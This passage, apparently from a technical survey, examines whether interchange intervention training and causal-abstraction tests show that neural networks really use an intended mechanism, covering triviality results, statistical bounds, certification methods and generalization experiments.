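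Geiger, Harding and Icard also rely on generalization, but in a different way. They compare the theorem with an older philosophical debate. Putnam and Searle argued that claims about what a system computes become trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. A common response was to require that the mapping respect causes and counterfactuals. The theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

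Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They agree that, in a minimal sense, the network implements every one of these algorithms, because the mapping lets an experimenter fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't observed, or after more training, and a contrived mapping is of little use for that.

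This reply has a drawback too, because a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may now explain very little. On the 2022 view, by contrast, abstraction reveals how the network works. Whether an explanation is good also depends on which new cases matter, and that varies with people's purposes. Success on held-out data isn't enough by itself, since Sutter and colleagues tested their parasite features on held-out examples and the interventions still worked. Changing the names was a more informative test because it removed something the mapping had relied on.

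### When the alignment is fixed and the weights are free

None of this applies directly to IIT, because its alignment is fixed and so the mapping can't contain a lookup table. But the weights are flexible and can encode the table instead.

Let f be the lower part of a network and g the upper part, so that the network computes g(f(x)). Let φ be the mapping from the theorem, applied to the layer between them. Now build a larger network in which the lower part computes φ(f(x)) and the upper part first applies the inverse mapping φ⁻¹ and then g. On an ordinary input the two mappings cancel:

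g(φ⁻¹(φ(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The new network therefore gives the same answers as the old one, but its middle layer passes every interchange intervention made directly on its neurons, without a learned mapping. So a fixed alignment does not rule out a lookup table if the network has enough capacity to represent one.

The Pythia experiment comes close to this construction. The reversible network and its inverse can be seen as extra layers inserted into the language model. The researchers fixed in advance which values to swap and trained only these layers, so the procedure was a restricted form of IIT. The combined network scored 100% on interventions but still couldn't do the task, because without an intervention the extra layers cancel out and leave the original model's behavior unchanged. The task loss that usually accompanies IIT would expose that failure, but not a lookup table built around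 a network that already solves the task.

On ordinary inputs, such a network restores the old activations and then computes as it did before. The algorithm's structure appears only when an intervention combines values from different inputs, so the network has a hidden pathway. An interventionist who looks only at the counterfactuals must say that this network uses the algorithm, but most people who ask how a network reaches its ordinary answers would say that it doesn't.

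This shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Because IIT can change the whole network, training could also find the intended structure, which will often be much simpler than a table covering every pair of inputs. The conjunction network needed only one small update. The triviality result therefore means that passing intervention tests after IIT doesn't guarantee that a network uses the intended mechanism, but it doesn't make the lookup table likely.

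### A valid abstraction that names the wrong cause

The lookup table is an extreme example, but an abstraction can also mislead in a model with only five variables. The inputs are X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃. X₂ affects only X₄, which has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

Suppose the high-level model is instead a simple chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂, and we align Y₁ with X₂, Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅. Y₂ is the only intermediate variable, so the test intervenes on it. On the input (0, 0), setting X₃ to 1 gives X₂ = 0, X₃ = 1 and X₅ = 1, and the chain gives the same values. The other cases also match, so the chain is a valid abstraction, but it identifies X₂ as the cause of the output when the real cause is X₁. The error appears on the input (1, 0), where the chain starts from 0 and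 predicts an output of 0, but the actual output is 1.

People look inside a network to learn its procedure, partly so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs. Someone who discovers that a network adds two numbers can predict its output for any pair. So the abstraction isn't valid just because the inputs are always equal and the two models then behave identically. The chain gets the procedure wrong even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), although the error becomes visible only when the inputs differ, as in (1, 0).

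More generally, causal models always need some assumption about the inputs. Any model with n possible inputs and a valid abstraction can be extended by attaching a different label from 1 to n to each input. One version of the extended model ignores the label. Another ignores labels up to n but adds 1 to all its values when the label is higher. The two versions agree on all n inputs, and the abstraction is valid for both. If an input labeled n + 1 is added, the abstraction can remain valid for the first version but fail for the second. Experiments on the original inputs cannot distinguish the two versions, so failure on a larger set of inputs does not by itself show that an explanation was wrong on the smaller set.

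That is a fair point about generalization, and it gives researchers a reason to state the assumptions their methods need. But it does not answer the original objection, because the chain is wrong about the cause on the inputs it was meant to explain.

One compromise is to limit the explanation to inputs where X₁ = X₂. Trained networks often rely on procedures that work for typical inputs and fail on specially constructed ones, so rejecting every explanation that holds only on a narrow set of inputs would be too strict. With this condition, the chain makes only correct predictions, but it still attributes the output to a variable that has no effect.

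The same thing could happen in IIT. Suppose that each digit in the picture puzzle always had its own colour, with every 7 in red. A network that stored colours and ignored shapes could pass every interchange intervention, because every source image would pair digits and colours in the same way. Based on the high-level model, we would conclude that the network works with recognised digits, but testing it on a blue 7 would show that it doesn't.

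### Three meanings of "uses the mechanism"

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three different claims.

*Matching on tested interventions* means that the network and the high-level model gave the same answers under the interventions that were run. Interchange intervention accuracy measures this. The random Pythia models reached 100%, so a network can match the high-level model on these interventions without being able to do the task.

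*Abstraction over a stated domain* means that the answers match for every base and source in a specified set of inputs, under a specified alignment. The zero-loss theorem establishes this, but how informative the result is depends on the domain and the alignment. The five-variable chain meets the definition for equal inputs, and a lookup table built into the weights can meet it for every input in the domain.

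*Sole route of the ordinary computation* means that when nobody intervenes, the network produces its answer only through the aligned parts, working as the high-level model describes. Swapping values between inputs gives only indirect evidence for this, because the claim is about runs without interventions. Deleting the aligned parts is a more direct test, and the supposed carry variable in Llama performed poorly on it.

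The lookup table shows that an abstraction may describe only one of several routes. Having a single route also doesn't guarantee an abstraction. Before its update, the conjunction network sent everything through its two aligned neurons but still failed six of the 32 interventions.

The first premise is true by definition if "using a mechanism" means that the mechanism is an abstraction of the network over a stated domain, and the interventionist account is a reasonable defence of that definition. But the premise does not hold in general if the phrase means that the network ordinarily computes its output only through that mechanism. A researcher who wants to know what a network will do without intervention usually needs to establish this second claim, and must combine a perfect intervention score with evidence from runs in which nothing was swapped.

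## What a finite sample of interventions can certify

The second premise is that the sampled pairs represent all the pairs the zero-loss theorem covers. Random sampling supports this premise well on average across pairs, but not for every individual pair.

### From measured accuracy to a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws pairs independently from a fixed distribution and uses none of them in training. Let r be the failure rate, the probability that a pair from this distribution gives mismatched answers. If r were 0.3%, the chance of no failures in 1,000 tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that r is at most 0.3%.

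If some tests fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured failure rate r̂ after n tests satisfies

|r̂ − r| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so a measured accuracy of 99% puts the true failure rate below 2.4%. Making the margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many tests. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of pairs, so a modest sample can support a claim about a huge population.

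But a low rate can still mean many failures. The natural language inference experiment had 250 billion possible training pairs, so a failure rate of 0.3% would allow about 750 million mismatches, while the theorem requires that there be none.

### Rare pairs and chosen pairs

The bound covers only pairs drawn from the tester's distribution. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 is of an unusual kind on which the network always fails. A run of 1,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of including none of these pairs. The bound remains correct, because they add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. But an adversary who knows about them can choose them every time and make the network fail every time.

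In practice, the worst case can be much worse than the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three circuits, which are small sets of a language model's components that earlier researchers had proposed to explain how it performs a task. The test replaced the activity outside each circuit with activity from a second input and measured how far the output moved from the full model's. For the circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence about two people, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged 5.15 across a million input pairs but reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for comparing years did better, and its top answer matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

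A tester can bound a high percentile of the error instead of the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and about 31,000 are enough for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. Neither bound limits the error on the single worst pair.

Their million pairs came from combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others, so one odd input affected 1,000 pairs. They therefore suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which widens the margin in Hoeffding's formula from 0.0014 to 0.043. The same correction applies to interchange interventions when a tester reuses a small set of inputs as bases and sources.

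Deliberate changes to the input can also overturn an explanation that looks sound on ordinary data. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied networks trained to replace the layers of a language model with more interpretable ones. In five model families, changing the input in ways that barely affected its meaning altered which features were dominant, and therefore the explanation.

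### Stopping early and looking for failures

Hoeffding's formula also assumes that the tester fixes the number of tests in advance, but researchers often check results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or test more cases like those that failed. Someone who computes a new 95% interval after every 100 tests has many chances to stop on a misleading one.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee gives bounds that allow for this. The tester first declares a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions. If Z is 1 when the network and the high-level model disagree and 0 when they agree, the certified quantity is

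F = 1 − E[Z], with the input drawn from D and the intervention from Π

The quantity being estimated is interchange intervention accuracy for a stated population of tests. The simplest version of the method divides the allowed error probability δ among all possible stopping points, so that the tester can stop at any time. The interval after n tests gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The chance that any interval in the whole sequence is wrong is therefore at most δ, whenever the tester stops. The margin is wider as a result. After 10,000 tests it is 0.034, compared with 0.0136 when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

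A second version needs far fewer tests. For each possible value m of the failure rate, it simulates a gambler who bets against m. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rules out m if the gambler ever does so. For a perfect abstraction, this version took 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 90%, while the simpler one took 889. If the number of tests were fixed in advance, 29 without a failure would be enough. In 500 simulated runs with a check after every ten tests, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

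Choosing tests adaptively requires a different correction. Each intervention comes from Π with probability 1 − α, and otherwise from a proposal distribution that the tester may revise after every result. The method weights each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under this mixture. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 1% of Π, the proposal always selects it, and α is 0.3. The mixture selects that swap 30.7% of the time, and each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, so on average the swap still counts for 1% of the total weight. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps any single result from dominating. The tester must fix each proposal before seeing its result.

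The bounds stay valid under adaptive testing, but in Asiaee's experiments adaptive testing did not clearly reduce the number of tests needed. Sampling guided by past failures took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor abstraction had a fidelity below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a borderline abstraction at 90%, it took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217. The poor abstraction failed almost half the time, so random tests found its failures easily, and the comparison provides little evidence about how well adaptive testing finds rare failures.

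The choice of Π can greatly change the estimated fidelity. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping the 256 of 512 units in a hidden layer whose activations varied most. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated fidelity was 99.0%, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was above 90%. When the chance was 50%, the estimate for the same abstraction fell to 68.9%. Both estimates are valid, since each measures fidelity under a different Π.

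Scores after IIT depend on the sampling rule in the same way. A network that solves the task but ignores every swap fails only when the swap should change the answer, so it scores 50% if that is true of half the test pairs and 90% if it is true of a tenth. An accuracy of 90%, reported on its own, could therefore come from a network in which the aligned part does nothing. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score from establishing that the abstraction captures the right causal structure, and the method only estimates a score.

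### Groups of inputs hidden by an average

Failures may be spread evenly over the inputs or concentrated in particular combinations. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases with a graph that has a point for each input and a line between each interchange-consistent pair. Two inputs are interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the high-level model, swaps in both directions give the answers that model predicts. The abstraction holds exactly on a group of inputs if every two points in the group have a line between them.

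Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and a few failures can split an otherwise coherent group. Li and colleagues therefore look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, so the match in their experiments is nearly exact.

Their simplest example is a small language model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of A, B and C is true half the time. They aligned the final answer with a location partway through the network and got an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs separated into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, while swaps between the groups often failed.

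This pattern makes sense if the location holds only C. A swap then fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The first condition has probability 1/2 and the second 3/8, so the expected accuracy is about 81%, close to the measured figure. The results by group suggest that the location holds one part of the formula, although the average alone makes it look like a noisy copy of the answer. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "A and B" and recovered the whole formula step by step.

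But high agreement within a group is not always good evidence. When "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so a swap between two such inputs passes no matter what the location holds. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' test of whether Llama-3.1-8B has a separate representation of the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city's language for another's should leave the answer as English, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. They conclude that the supposed language variable only separates a few large clusters.

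A third experiment is more informative because the correct answer varies within the group. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements about people filling containers and then had to recall who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that it finds the person by the statement's position. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent. The hypothesis worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the statements in the middle.

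Because the search selects groups for their high agreement, the scores inside them are biased upwards. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to assign new inputs to groups. In the recall task, a classifier that used the model's internal features identified the group of new inputs with 98% accuracy. A tester could declare such a group as the input distribution and certify the abstraction on fresh pairs from it. The resulting claim would be narrower than an average over all inputs, but more useful.

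### Certificates that cover untested interventions

One way to avoid sampling is to check everything in a limited domain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a circuit that closes quotation marks on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses methods from neural network verification to prove that circuits remain faithful across continuous ranges of inputs. These guarantees cover the worst case within the chosen domain but don't apply outside it.

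Another way is to assume that the correct abstraction is on a known list and run only the interventions that distinguish the candidates. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, test this on a simplified version of the picture puzzle used for IIT. Each image has a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit, in red or green ink. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. The network has to classify the left digit as small or large if the pointer is small, and the right digit if the pointer is large.

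The auditor sees the network only on images where large digits are red and small ones are green. The network processes each digit with a separate encoder that ends in a single on-or-off unit. That unit could be responding to shape alone, to colour alone, to both together or to either one. With four possibilities for each of the three digits, 4³ = 64 candidate abstractions fit everything the auditor has seen.

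More images of the same kind cannot narrow the list. Suppose two candidates both fit the observations but disagree on a share d of the possible interventions. An auditor who relies on observation alone must give the same report whichever is true, so in one of the two cases the report must be wrong on at least d/2 of the interventions. For interventions that change at most two things, Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate that this minimum error rate is 36%, averaged over images.

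The ambiguity mattered in the trained networks. Five networks trained only on images with matching ink and size were 100% accurate on new images of that kind, but they had learned to use colour. The intended abstraction, which uses shape, mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two things. When 1% of the training digits had the other ink, the error rate fell to 6%.

As in the earlier example of the red 7s, even interchange interventions on every pair of the auditor's images would not reveal the difference. Revealing it requires images that break the pattern, such as a large green digit.

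Khanzadeh and colleagues get these images by recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size. Their procedure runs the smallest edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, removes the candidates that predicted the wrong answer, and repeats until the rest agree on every intervention within the chosen limit. For edits that change at most two things, it needed at most six of the 21 possible interventions per image. The certificate covers all 21 for that image and has no error probability.

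The guarantee holds only if the network's true abstraction is among the candidates. Every certificate was correct in the 53,496 runs that met this condition, which covered edits, swaps of internal units and several ways of choosing tests. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built ten networks that violated the condition for swaps of internal units. In these networks, the unit for the pointer encoded the digit's size, but the output depended on a second encoder instead of that unit. All 64 candidates wrongly predicted that changing the unit could redirect the answer. Because they agreed, testing this prediction could not help the procedure choose between them. With a limit of two changes, every certificate that covered these internal swaps was wrong.

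Twenty additional interventions, chosen at random, exposed 93% of the wrong certificates. Random checks are much less likely to catch rare errors. A certificate that is wrong on 10% of interventions has about a 12% chance of passing twenty random checks, and one that is wrong on 1% has about an 82% chance.

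## Whether the trained structure holds on new kinds of input

An error bound or a certificate applies only to the inputs the tester declared, but the third premise is that a network that matches the high-level model on its training inputs will also match it on other kinds of input. Agreement on one set of inputs does not guarantee this, as the puzzle with the red 7s showed, so the evidence has to come from experiments whose test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. The paper that introduced IIT reports such experiments on three tasks.

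### Digits in unfamiliar positions

In Geiger and colleagues' picture puzzle, the top-left digit points to the answer, which is in one of the other three positions. The training grids never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. They therefore lack ten of the 30 combinations of digit and answer position, one for each digit, and the test grids contain the missing ones.

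The gaps also create a misleading pattern. When the pointer is from 4 to 6, it selects the bottom-left digit, which is never a 4, 5 or 6 in training. The network can learn to rule out those three answers from the pointer alone, and it will then give wrong answers on the test grids.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18 in six ways. Standard training used only the task loss. Multi-task training added four linear classifiers, each predicting the digit in one position from its quadrant of activations, and adjusted the network's weights to make these predictions accurate. Data augmentation replaced a random quadrant of one image with a random quadrant of another and used the high-level model to label the result. IIT used typed swaps, which can move a digit's activations from one position to another. The other two methods were IIT combined with the multi-task loss, and IIT with swaps only within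 the same position.

| Training method | Correct answers, training (%) | Correct answers, test (%) | Intervention accuracy, training (%) | Intervention accuracy, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
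| IIT, same position only | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

Standard training produced a network that was nearly perfect on the training grids but got every test grid wrong. The multi-task loss alone made no difference, so making the digits easier to read from the activations was not enough. IIT raised test accuracy from 0% to 93.93%, and adding the multi-task loss raised it to 96.01%.

The last row matters most for the third premise. When swaps stayed within the same position, the network scored 99.47% on training interventions, slightly higher than with full IIT, but only 16.88% on test interventions. It also got almost every test answer wrong. A researcher who had only the training grids could not have told from the intervention scores which of the two networks would generalize.

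The difference comes from the combinations each kind of swap can create. Suppose the base grid has a 1 as its pointer and an 8 at the top right, so the answer is 8. A swap within the same position replaces the 8 with the source's top-right digit, which is never a 1, 2 or 3, so the resulting arrangement could already have appeared in a training image. A swap between positions can instead copy a 2 from the source's bottom left to the base's top right. The high-level model then outputs 2, and the loss trains the network to do the same, although no training image has a 2 at the top right. Since every digit appears in at least two answer positions, these swaps can supply all ten missing combinations.

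The layers below the swap still never process an image with a 2 at the top right. This probably matters little, because ResNet18 applies the same filters across the whole image, and a 2 produces similar activations wherever it appears. The aligned layer is also very early in the network, right after the first pooling step. Its quadrants probably hold something closer to a filtered picture of each digit than to a recognised digit, so swapping them has much the same effect as swapping parts of the image. That would explain why data augmentation came within about three points of IIT. It also fits the standard network's score of 88.80% on training interventions, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to convolutions keeping information in place.

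The trained structure carried over to new images, but IIT had already trained the upper layers on the combinations that made those images new. This result is useful to anyone who knows which combinations the data lack. It gives much less reason to expect success on kinds of new input that the swaps do not cover.

### Commands in a grid world

The second task, ReaSCAN, tests the network on several kinds of new input. The network receives a grid of objects and a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and must produce the whole sequence of actions that brings an agent to the target. The high-level model identifies the target's size, colour and shape, finds the target in the grid, and computes the horizontal and vertical distances to it. Besides using the three blocks for size, colour and shape, Geiger and colleagues aligned the two distances with the two halves of the decoder's starting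 state, a list of 100 activations. The decoder is the part of the network that produces the actions.

They withheld four kinds of example from training. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the entire action sequence was right, averaged over three runs.

| Withheld from training | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands mentioning a yellow square | 55.98 | 76.91 | 74.12 | 80.37 |
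| Commands mentioning a small cylinder | 41.67 | 39.46 | 65.65 | 74.84 |
| Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 14.72 |
| Sequences of more than ten actions | 5.72 | 9.05 | 10.20 | 25.82 |

IIT helped with the new colour and size combinations. For yellow squares, the multi-task loss did about as well, since the difference of less than three points is smaller than the spread between runs. The gain for small cylinders is clearer. As in the picture puzzle, swaps can create the missing cases. Training included yellow circles and red squares, and putting the colour block from a yellow circle into a red square gives a yellow square.

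With targets in a new direction, south-west, IIT alone got 0.26% of sequences right. It got 10.20% of long sequences right, which is hard to distinguish from the 5.72% for standard training because the runs varied by several points. Even the combined method failed on most examples of both kinds. IIT alone also responded poorly to interventions, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 5.24% for south-western targets and 4.75% for long sequences.

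Missing combinations may not fully explain the failure, because a swap could, in principle, put the horizontal distance from a run with a north-west target into a run with a south-east target, which would make the high-level model walk south-west. Swapping distances could also produce routes of more than ten actions. One possible reason for the failure is that the decoder also attends directly to the command and the grid, so it can use information besides the two aligned distances. The choice of alignment may also have contributed, since Geiger and colleagues found that it substantially affected how well the networks generalized.

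### Right answers without the tested structure

The third task, natural language inference, separates correct behaviour from the intended structure. It uses artificial sentence pairs from the MQNLI dataset. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In the example, happily eating some stale bread entails eating some bread, and the model combines this relation with the rest of the sentences to get the answer.

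Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, on the hardest split of the data that a learner could still solve by combining what it had memorised. Earlier fine-tuning had reached about 90% on the test set. They aligned the variable with the activations at the position of the first sentence's verb, and tried this in six different layers. Accuracy was lower when they used one of the first few layers. When they used layer 6 or a later one, networks trained with IIT were nearly perfect on both the task and the interventions.

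Data augmentation also gave perfect answers. It replaced the verb phrases in one pair of sentences with those from another, which left little in the test that was new to the network. But interchange intervention accuracy stayed very low, so the network could generalize well without the intended structure at the chosen location. The network may still have stored the variable elsewhere, because data augmentation does not reward storing the relation above one particular verb. A search with DAS might have found it.

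On the picture puzzle, by contrast, training with augmentation produced a score of 92.00% on test interventions. The convolutions in that network tend to keep each digit's information in its own quadrant. BERT mixes information between words at every layer, so it can store the relation in many different places and still solve the task.

### Characters inside tokens

Later applications of IIT give mixed evidence about new inputs. The most relevant one concerns spelling. Language models usually read text in chunks called tokens, which are often several letters long, and do not reliably learn which letters a token contains. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained T5-small, a small language model, to store each letter separately.

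They reserved a block of 16 numbers in an early layer for each character of a token. They used typed swaps, which can copy a block from one character position to another, so that a letter would have the same format at every position. In one task, the model has to reverse a string. With the base "abc" and the source "def", replacing the block for c with the block for d should change the output from "cba" to "dba".

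On tokens absent from training, accuracy at reversing strings rose from 0.25% to 28.01%, and accuracy at unscrambling words rose from 2.91% to 72.63%. The gain averaged about 28 percentage points across five tests with unseen tokens, but was less than one point for correcting single misspelled words.

But IIT had not given the model a way to work out the letters in a token it had never encountered. At test time, Huang and colleagues therefore fed it familiar tokens and overwrote their character blocks with an average representation of each letter in the unseen token. This test, itself an intervention, shows that the later layers can often use letters in new combinations once somebody has supplied them, which is good evidence that the blocks hold reusable representations of letters. It does not show that the whole network generalizes to new tokens unaided. The ordinary T5 model also got no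 comparable help.

Without this help, the gains were smaller. In a word-search task, the model had to find a hidden reversed word that matched a definition. IIT improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.0 points when the test used overlapping words, paraphrased definitions or both. It helped more with misspellings that could be corrected only by using the surrounding sentence, raising accuracy from 36.59% to 46.55%. For reversing strings, using ByT5, a related model that reads individual characters, was simpler and worked better. ByT5 reached 99.09% on the unseen-token test without IIT.

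### Glucose, compression and longer texts

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used a less tidy high-level model, a simulator of type 1 diabetes that tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the intestine and the insulin in the liver. They built a network of 13 modules, connected in the same way as the simulator's equations, and trained it to predict blood glucose at four times after breakfast. To make this possible, they reduced the simulation to a single time step and removed two feedback loops.

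Predictions 30 minutes after the meal had a mean squared error of 255.60 with IIT and 301.47 without it, averaged over ten runs. These correspond to typical errors of about 16.0 and 17.4 mg/dL. Average errors were also lower with IIT at 45, 60 and 120 minutes, but the results overlapped considerably between runs, and Esponera and Cinà did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. When they restored the feedback loops, the original network design still had lower average errors with IIT at all four times, but a smaller version had a mean squared error of 1,284 with IIT at 60 minutes, compared with 977 without it.

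The study gives little evidence about how the network would handle new kinds of patient. Esponera and Cinà generated 200 virtual patients for training and validation from distributions based on 30 original ones, then tested the network on those 30. The mix of ages differed, with adults making up 183 of the 200 generated patients and ten of the 30 test patients. But the network had some training data for every age group, and both sets came from the same simulator. Esponera and Cinà also point out that if the expert knowledge in the high-level model is wrong, IIT will train the network to follow the error.

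*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) used IIT to compress BERT into a smaller model. The large model served as the high-level model, and the small one learned to respond to swaps as the large one did. Compared with ordinary compression, this lowered a six-layer model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts missing words, from 15.69 to 13.45. It also raised the model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 75.80 to 77.14. Unlike the picture puzzle, these standard benchmarks do not withhold particular combinations. The explanation method *CAuSE* also worked on several datasets, but it needs retraining for each combination of dataset and classifier, so that result shows how widely the method applies, not how well a single trained network handles new kinds of input.

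Responses to interventions may generalize less well than ordinary performance. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* includes tests in which language models trained on inputs of 16 to 128 tokens reported on their internal activations in inputs of up to 512 tokens. The models generalized to some extent, and those trained on longer inputs declined more slowly, but accuracy fell more under intervention than on ordinary runs. The training method differs from IIT, but the result bears directly on the third premise, because a model's ordinary accuracy may overstate how well its trained responses to interventions hold on new inputs.

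### Predicting failures from internal variables

The case for using causal variables to check individual new inputs is better. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a variable found on familiar inputs can help predict when a language model will be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters.

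Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a high-level model of the task and uses DAS to locate its intermediate variable. For each new input, they record the activations that hold this variable and insert them into k familiar inputs that the language model answers correctly. The high-level model predicts what each answer should become if the new input's answer came from the variable in the usual way. The score for the new input is then

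score = (number of runs that give the predicted answer) / k

A high score suggests that the model computed the variable properly, so its answer to the new input is probably right, while a low score suggests that it reached its answer in some other way. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, whereas a probe for correctness has to be trained on both right and wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, each with two changes that left the underlying problem the same but made the model less accurate. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. In one task, the model works out which of two people receives an object. Changing the language of the names reduced its accuracy from 98% to 83%. Scoring answers by the model's own confidence then gave an AUC-ROC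 of 0.767, while scoring them by counterfactual simulation gave 0.997. In another task, the model judges whether a price falls within a range. When the currency format changed, confidence gave 0.631 and counterfactual simulation gave 0.856.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It was less useful where the high-level model captured little of the task. Ordinary questions from MMLU, an exam that covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, shared no structure except their multiple-choice format, and confidence did slightly better on them, at 0.810 compared with 0.785.

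This supports the idea that internal causal structure is connected to generalization, but not the third premise as it stands, because the method uses the activations for each new input, and these often show that the usual computation has failed. A researcher with only the intervention score from familiar inputs would not know which new inputs were affected.

In the same experiments, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better predictors of whether the model's answer was correct, but this relationship disappeared as interchange intervention accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy but still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A mistake later in the computation would then leave them unaffected.

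*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) shows how a mechanism can fail on new inputs even when the model has the necessary knowledge. It studies transformers that must combine two facts, such as a person's employer and the city where that employer is based. For familiar kinds of combination, the intermediate fact appears in the earlier layers, and restoring the activations there helps recover the final answer. For unfamiliar ones, it appears only from about the seventh layer, which seems to be too late for the second step, and the final answer never becomes readable. A model that runs the same layers repeatedly does better, because it can still use the intermediate fact on a later pass.

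None of the models in these two studies was trained with IIT, so none was rewarded for responding correctly to swaps. Counterfactual simulation might predict errors less accurately in a network trained with IIT, if that network responds to an inserted variable but does not rely on it in ordinary runs. Applying the method to such networks, on inputs that their training swaps did not cover, would test this directly.

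## Computation in parts of the network that training left alone

A network can respond correctly to an inserted variable and still do much of its computation outside the aligned parts. The fourth premise is that the aligned parts do all the computation, but IIT never swaps the remaining parts, called outside parts from here on. While building InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues found that outside parts can affect the output even when interchange intervention accuracy is perfect.

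### A network that computes 3x + 2

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with the function 3x + 2 and a network that has three internal parts, only one of them aligned. Suppose the high-level model computes V = 3x + 2 and then copies V to its output. The network's three parts are A, B and C, and the alignment pairs V with A:

A = x, B = 2A, C = 2, output = A + B + C

The output is x + 2x + 2, so every answer is right. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, swapping V in the high-level model gives 14. In the network, the swap sets A to 4. B depends on A, so it becomes 8, and the output is 4 + 8 + 2 = 14. The two outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero. But A only copies x and doesn't hold 3x + 2, because B doubles x and C adds the 2.

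Changing the outside parts reveals this. The high-level model has no variable for B or C, so changing either should leave the answer for the base input at 5.

| Change to the base run (x = 1) | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A from the source | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B from the source | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| C from the source | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
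| C set to zero | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

IIT detects some outside computation. If B took x directly from the input instead of from A, putting 4 into A would leave B at 2, and the output would be 8 instead of 14. IIT misses computation that happens after the aligned part, and outside contributions that cancel, such as one part adding x and another subtracting it.

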